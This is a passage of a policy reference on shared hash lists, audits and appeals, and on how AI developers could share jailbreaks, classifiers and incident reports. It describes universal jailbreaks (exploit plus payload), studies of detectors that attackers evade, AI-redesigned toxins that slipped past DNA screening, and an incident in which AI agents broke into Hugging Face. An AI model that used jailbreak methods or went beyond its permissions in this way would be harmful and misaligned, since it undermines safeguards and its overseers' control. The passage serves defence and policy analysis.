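NCMEC's audit shows that outsiders can check illegal material without taking it off site. Concentrix hired nine moderators to work at NCMEC's secure site in Rochester, New York. NCMEC trained them to use its systems but didn't direct their work after they started. Two moderators separately compared each of 538,922 images and videos with the definition in US law. They found 59 exceptions: 50 didn't meet the definition, five were cartoons, two wouldn't play, and two showed a person who the moderators couldn't tell was a child or not. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

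The moderators completed nearly 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40–65% of their working time on reviewing. Assuming eight-hour days, that is about four to six seconds per review, even though three in five of the files were videos. That is long enough to notice a holiday photograph or a music video, but not to consider carefully whether someone is 17 or 19. The audit is therefore good evidence that the list contained very few obvious mistakes in late 2023, but weaker evidence about borderline cases, if the list had many.

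The IWF invites inspectors to examine its methods as well as its lists. In November 2022 Sir Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge, spent two days there with specialists in computer security, psychology and police databases. They sampled web addresses and hashes, sat with analysts and reviewed the complaints. Internal checkers were questioning 8–10% of analysts' decisions, mostly over technical points, which the inspectors thought reasonable. The IWF says the checkers and analysts report to different directors.

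The inspectors were satisfied that the decisions were consistent, but they didn't publish how many items they sampled or how many they thought were wrong. Their detailed findings went only to the IWF. At least one inspection was also late. The IWF promises an inspection every two years on its *Audits and inspections* page, but the one before Hedley's 2022 visit was in November 2019 (IWF, 2019). An outside academic also reviewed the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report* for 2025, which is useful but doesn't check the hash list.

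No outsider appears to have examined the items behind GIFCT's hashes, since BSR's assessment and the 2024 review both relied on discussions. Auditors could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the 408,000 distinct items. If 30 items in a sample of 3,000 didn't belong, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. Auditors would have to visit the companies that hold the files. They should also sample new entries soon after members add them, while the files still exist, and publish how many older entries nobody could check.

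Vetted researchers could answer different questions, such as whether Arabic-language news reports trigger more false matches than English ones. Much of this work would require only labels, dates, languages and outcomes, not the videos themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. A shared body could write similar access into its membership agreement and extend it to smaller companies' data and the shared list.

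### Where affected people can complain

People in the EU can take some moderation disputes to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) covers November 2024 to August 2025, when the centre received nearly 10,000 disputes, more than 3,300 of them within its remit. It made over 1,500 decisions, more than three-quarters of which overturned the platform's. These results show that a complaints route can find mistakes that companies didn't correct themselves. The overturn rate doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and a platform may lose some disputes simply by not defending them.

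A user can't challenge a shared hash without knowing that it contributed to the decision. Even a successful appeal may restore only one post on one platform and leave the bad entry in the shared database. The company should tell the user about the database where it safely can, and tell the shared body when it reverses a decision so the body can review the entry.

By the 2022 inspection, nobody had ever used the IWF's procedure for challenging a takedown. This may mean that the IWF makes very few mistakes, but it would be stronger evidence if everyone affected knew about the decision and knew they could appeal. *Informal Censorship*, a critique by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, points out that internet providers don't have to put a notice on a page they block. It calls for the IWF to require notices and to publish the number, results and reasoning of appeals.

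Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, concluded in the IWF's 2014 *Human Rights Audit* that courts could also review the IWF's decisions, even though it is a private organisation. He recommended appointing a retired judge to oversee disputes. An AI body would probably need a quick way to settle disputes like this, because a researcher who loses access to a model can't wait months for a court.

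### What AI developers publish

In its updates, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) mostly provides evidence of activity. It claims safety improvements without giving figures for use or effect, and doesn't mention any warnings that turned out to be wrong.

Individual developers publish more, though unevenly. OpenAI's totals for reports to NCMEC measure activity. The threat reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic contain evidence of use, but they cover only selected cases, so readers can't tell how many attacks a company missed or how many innocent customers it banned. Amazon's figures for flagged and confirmed training data are rare evidence about accuracy.

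Developers could measure the effect of sharing jailbreaks much more easily than GIFCT can measure the effect of sharing hashes. They could run a shared jailbreak on each member's model when the warning arrives and again a month later. If it worked on four models the first time and one the second, three developers probably fixed that weakness. This wouldn't prove that the warning caused the fixes, or that a slightly different jailbreak would fail, but it would be better evidence than a general statement that safety has improved.

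### What can stay secret

BSR advised the Tech Coalition to be open about Lantern but warned that offenders might learn how to manipulate the system, companies might face legal scrutiny, and governments might try to force access to it. The first risk is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, the details of an account under investigation, or the exact threshold that triggers an alert. An attacker would gain very little from learning, for example, that members sent 140 warnings last year and usually responded within three days.

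Legal scrutiny is a weaker reason for secrecy, because disclosure is partly meant to allow it. Still, companies may share less if every number could end up in a lawsuit. A body with only six members could publish combined totals, so that readers can't easily tell which company was slow, and give the individual figures to an auditor. It could also wait to disclose a weakness until members have fixed it.

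The table below is this reference's own inference from these gaps, not a standard that any of the bodies has adopted.

| Kind of evidence | Minimum annual disclosure for a shared AI body |
|---|---|
| Activity | Warnings sent, by type, and how many members sent at least one |
| Use | Share of warnings that recipients tested or investigated, the median time they took, and how many fixes or account closures followed |
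| Accuracy | Warnings withdrawn and why, the result of an outside check on a random sample, and appeals received and upheld |
| Effect | Share of shared jailbreaks that still worked on members' models after 30 and 90 days |

Members would have to agree when they join to supply these figures, since a voluntary survey would leave the same gaps as Lantern's. The body should publish response times and withdrawals alongside the number of warnings, because otherwise a company could look more cooperative by splitting one warning into ten.

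## Where matching known items fails for new AI risks

Companies can only match what someone has already found, so a shared list can be accurate, up to date and open to auditors and still miss most of the harm. This limit mattered less for the Christchurch video once companies had hashed it, because people kept uploading the same recording for years. It would matter a great deal if an AI system did something dangerous that nobody had seen before.

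### How much a list can catch

The limit is easiest to see as a formula. For all the harmful events in a given period:

share caught = r × c × m

- r is the share of events that repeat a known item
- c is the share of those items that are on the shared list
- m is the chance that the software recognises a repeat of a listed item.

A company catches an event only if the event is a repeat, the original is on the list, and the software makes the match. The share of events caught is therefore the product of three rates. Suppose 80% of events are repeats, the list covers 70% of the items they repeat, and the software recognises 90% of those. The companies then catch 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%, of all events. If only 5% of events are repeats, the same list and software catch about 3%.

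| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.7 and m = 0.9 | 50% | 3.2% |
| Better list (c = 0.95) | 68% | 4.3% |
| Perfect matching (m = 1) | 56% | 3.5% |
| Perfect list and perfect matching | 80% | 5% |

These values are invented, but the share caught can never exceed r. A shared body can raise c by recruiting more members and m by using better software. It has little control over r, which depends mainly on what attackers do.

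For CSAM, r is probably high, since about half the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 repeated other files in the reports. The true shares of repeats may be lower, because hash matching makes repeats much easier to find than new material. No comparable figure exists for AI misuse.

Delay also lowers c. If a company finds an item on Friday and lists it on Monday, the list can't catch the copies that people upload over the weekend. Strictly, c should count an item once for every time it recurs, so a short list of the most popular items may catch more than a long list of rare ones.

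The formula counts every event equally, though some do far more damage than others. Suppose criminals commit 999 familiar frauds that cost $10,000 each, and someone carries out one new kind of attack that costs $1 billion. A list that stops half the frauds would stop about half of all the events but prevent only about $5 million of the damage, or 0.5% of the total.

A list also can't help until after a first case. Later copies of a propaganda video often do more harm than the first upload, so a list can still prevent much of the harm. But the first engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe, and adding an entry afterwards would help little. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* makes a similar point about biological safeguards, which can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker finds the gap.

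### How far AI risks repeat

AI risks range from files that anyone can copy exactly to events with no precedent, and companies need to share different things about them.

| | Examples | What companies could share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Known illegal images, malware files | Hashes |
| Near-repeats | Attack templates, new accounts run by the same people, servers they use again | Patterns, a few examples, trained classifiers, account details |
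| New events | A capability nobody foresaw, a model acting outside its instructions | Test suites, fixes, accounts of what went wrong |

Existing hash lists can identify exact copies. But malware may become harder to match by hash, because a criminal can ask a model to rewrite a program, which changes its hash.

Most jailbreaks are probably near-repeats of earlier ones. Researchers often divide a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, which gets round the model's safeguards, and a payload, the harmful request. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with almost any payload. If a user keeps the exploit and changes the question, the hash of the whole prompt changes, but a classifier trained on the exploit can still detect it. The jailbreaks that Frontier Model Forum members exchange are useful mainly for this reason.

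A list of known incidents could not have included the break-in at Hugging Face before OpenAI's agents carried it out in July 2026. Other developers can now give their own agents a similar task in a sealed environment and see whether they try the same thing. A developer that discovers an unexpected capability in its model can also send its competitors a test for it, since their models may have the same capability without anyone having noticed. But these tests cover only what developers thought to test, so they can't rule out behavior that nobody anticipated.

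Whether an event counts as a repeat depends partly on how broadly companies describe it. If two people ask for ransomware in different words, the second request is a repeat when companies describe what was asked for, but not when they record the exact text. A broader description therefore raises r, but it also matches more harmless cases, as a loose threshold does in perceptual hashing.

### Whether shared jailbreaks help against unseen ones

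If a classifier could learn a whole family of attacks from one example, companies could deal with near-repeats almost as easily as with exact copies. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, using six jailbreaking strategies, such as writing a request in code or leading up to it over several messages.

In the main test, each defence could learn from one successful example of each attack strategy. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the most effective defence trained a classifier on them to block similar prompts. This reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of variants the classifier hadn't seen by 93.6%.

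These variants were fairly close to the originals. For example, the classifier learned from requests in a Caesar cipher or number codes and was then tested on requests in Morse code. The experiment is good evidence that one example of an attack can protect a model against similar attacks, but it doesn't show what would happen with a strategy outside the original six.

Another defence used text patterns, which are closer to a hash list. With one example per strategy, it reduced the success of attacks of the same kind more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants than the trained classifier did.

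Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier had the full set. A shared body could do this work once and send every member the trained classifier.

Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, which may be difficult if the answer looks harmless. They also acknowledged that attackers who knew how rapid response worked might find ways around it, and that it may not be enough if a single answer can do great harm.

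In real use, attackers keep changing their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, reduced its misses over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand harmless prompts. That rate would still mean a million false alarms in a billion harmless prompts.

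These results may be too optimistic for today's services. The data are almost three years old, and the study assumed that attackers weren't trying to avoid the detector. For part of the dataset, Piet and colleagues also sampled jailbreaks from a website in proportion to users' votes, so popular jailbreaks recur partly because of this sampling.

Weekly retraining works only if attacks change gradually, because the detector has to recognise some of the newer ones to learn from them. For completely new attacks, Piet and colleagues tried another method, which extracts the possible exploit from a suspicious prompt, attaches it to other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the detector had missed. The method needs no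 earlier example of an attack, so companies could share the procedure before anyone has seen the attack.

Later studies have tried to detect attacks without training on them. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which concerns models that accept pictures as well as text, warns that detectors trained on known attacks may not generalise. Its detector is trained on safe and unsafe requests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that examines a model's internal activity and is trained without real jailbreaks. The researchers tested it on two small, older models with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, whereas real services receive far more harmless ones. Developers could share the method, but each would probably have to fit it to its own model.

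A shared body also needs to know when a new kind of attack has begun. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares a series of attack prompts with each known source of attacks and raises an alarm only if the prompts look unusual for all of them. The method becomes more reliable as more prompts arrive, so it may miss an attack the first time someone uses it. A shared body could still use it to decide when to collect fresh examples for the kind of training that Peng and colleagues tested.

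These studies make a fairly high m plausible for near-repeats, at least when attackers don't adapt to the defence. None of them measures r.

### What happened to DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order have relied on lists for years, and AI has already exposed a weakness in this approach. When a laboratory orders a genetic sequence, the company's software compares it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the company investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Like GIFCT, the system is mostly voluntary in the United States. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article by industry executive Gammack, calls it "largely an honor system".

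The lists work well for known items. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent developers of screening tools a set of unlabelled sequences, and every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous ones. Many of the disagreements between tools came from different definitions of a dangerous sequence, a problem GIFCT's members share.

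*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study in *Science*, tested whether screening tools would also recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this redesign to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but is meant to keep the sense. The team generated about 76,000 designs from 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The team made none of the designed proteins, so it's unclear how many would have been dangerous.

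Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants before the fix, and that detection sometimes fell to zero for variants of the poison ricin. After most suppliers had updated their software, average detection was 72%. The 23% and 72% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for a single tool and the second is an average.

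*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives a much higher figure of 97% after the fix. The two post-fix figures probably cover different groups of designs. Ticong adds that the updated tools caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs, so the 97% may refer to those.

Adding all 76,000 designs to the list would not have solved the problem, since AI could produce another 76,000. The team instead developed algorithms that could detect such variants, which suppliers built into their tools.

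The improvement also carried over to a harder test. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tried four updated tools and found that two performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but different versions of both did better. They also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that the AI tools tested may not be able to disguise a protein well enough to escape the updated software without spoiling its function. They expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve.

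In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that screening consider what a protein would do as well as what it resembles. They would start with small models that each answer a narrow question, such as whether a company can confidently rule out that a sequence makes one kind of toxin. An expert would examine the doubtful cases.

Their plan for sharing these models would let a company search for dangerous material without holding it, as a hash does. Secure research institutions would keep the sensitive training data, and trusted DNA companies would receive only the trained models. The companies would report anonymised patterns of matches so that researchers could improve the models. An AI safety body could do the same with classifiers for dangerous requests. But developers of DNA screening tools had only begun developing such methods, and Wittmann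 and colleagues said in July 2026 that none was ready for routine use.

DNA companies have almost no experience from which to estimate r. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, said that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News. The rarity of attempts is reassuring, but it means the evidence for the screening tools comes from tests, not from real attackers.

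The outcome also depends on how many companies take part. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. This assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers don't screen. If they can, they will order from one of those. Someone looking for help with a weapon could likewise choose an AI developer outside the shared body, if its model was capable enough.

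### Why more may repeat than it seems

An r of 0.05 may be too pessimistic for deliberate misuse of AI. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks used so far are universal, because a jailbreak that works for only one request takes more effort and can't be reused. They give no count, but the reasoning is plausible, since criminals have little reason to invent a new method while the old one works.

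Matching known items could help prevent even an unprecedented catastrophe if someone reuses a known method. For example, someone might use a well-known jailbreak to ask for help with an entirely new weapon, and a developer could block the request by recognising the jailbreak. This is probably the best reason for AI companies to share jailbreaks, even though a list of known harms might catch only a small share of events.

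Matching known jailbreaks works less well against a patient attacker with plenty of money, who could develop a private jailbreak and save it for one important request. It also doesn't cover people who ask for what they want without a jailbreak, or a model that causes harm without anyone asking it to.

Most attackers may be less careful. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may first try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word. If a developer notices this, it may have time to block the exploit before anyone uses it for something serious. No one knows how often this happens.

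A weakness in one model often affects others, which is another reason to share. Peng and colleagues tested 18 combinations of strategy and model, and all but one succeeded at least once before the researchers added their defences. This is fairly weak evidence, because even a low success rate counted and the attacks didn't have to use the same wording on every model. Several DNA screening tools also missed redesigned proteins, probably because all the tools relied on similarity to known sequences.

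A warning is most useful when an attacker moves from one company to the next. Suppose a new attack works on six developers' models and someone tries it on each in turn. Without sharing, the attack is new to every developer. If the first developer notices it and warns the others in time, the other five can recognise it as a repeat. The warning won't help if the attacker tries all six models on the same afternoon or gets everything they need from the first.

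The first case can come from a test instead of a real attack. Microsoft's team discovered the gap in DNA screening through an exercise, with no sign that anyone had exploited it. A shared AI body could also pay testers to look for weaknesses, which would help in some cases where waiting for an attacker would be disastrous. Testers can still miss things, and the work may take a long time. Microsoft's protein project began in autumn 2023 with one scientist's worry about AI and toxins, and the team published its results two years later.

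### What software security and aviation share instead

Companies that report software vulnerabilities share a description of the flaw and, if possible, a fix. A hash helps a company recognise one malicious file, but a good fix can stop every attack that depends on the same flaw, including attacks nobody has written yet. With such a fix, the value of r matters much less, because the protection doesn't depend on the next attack resembling the last one.

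Microsoft's team deliberately borrowed from cybersecurity in handling a gap in DNA screening. It called the gap a "zero day", the term for a previously unknown flaw, and adapted the approach of computer emergency response teams, which coordinate responses to software flaws. The team discussed whom it could safely tell and helped suppliers update their tools. This coordination was easier than it would be in many industries because the team needed to work with only a few suppliers of screening software. Other researchers can request the sensitive data through a biosecurity organisation that controls access.

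AI developers can seldom fix a model as cleanly as a programmer fixes a line of code. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues point out. A separate classifier is easier to update, so a "fix" for AI will often be a new classifier that makes an attack less likely to succeed but leaves the weakness in the model.

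Aviation, one of the models the Frontier Model Forum names, suggests that companies could share the causes of events that don't involve an attacker. If a crew nearly lands on the wrong runway because two rows of lights look alike, the airport can change the lights before another crew makes the same mistake. If investigators trace a crash to a cracked part, regulators can order airlines to inspect that part on every aircraft of the same type. These fixes can prevent later incidents that look different from the first, as long as they have the same cause.

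A developer whose agent acted outside its instructions could describe the task, the permissions the agent had, what the monitoring missed and how staff stopped the agent. Other developers could then recreate the situation with their own agents. The results would be harder to interpret than those of an aircraft part inspection, because two companies' models may differ in ways that neither company understands. A developer whose agent behaved well in the test would therefore have only a little reassurance.

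This approach also depends on near misses happening before a disaster. If agents often try to access systems they aren't allowed to use and usually fail, developers have plenty of incidents to study. But if a model gains a dangerous capability in a new version, and someone uses it before the developer tests for it, there may be no near miss to report.
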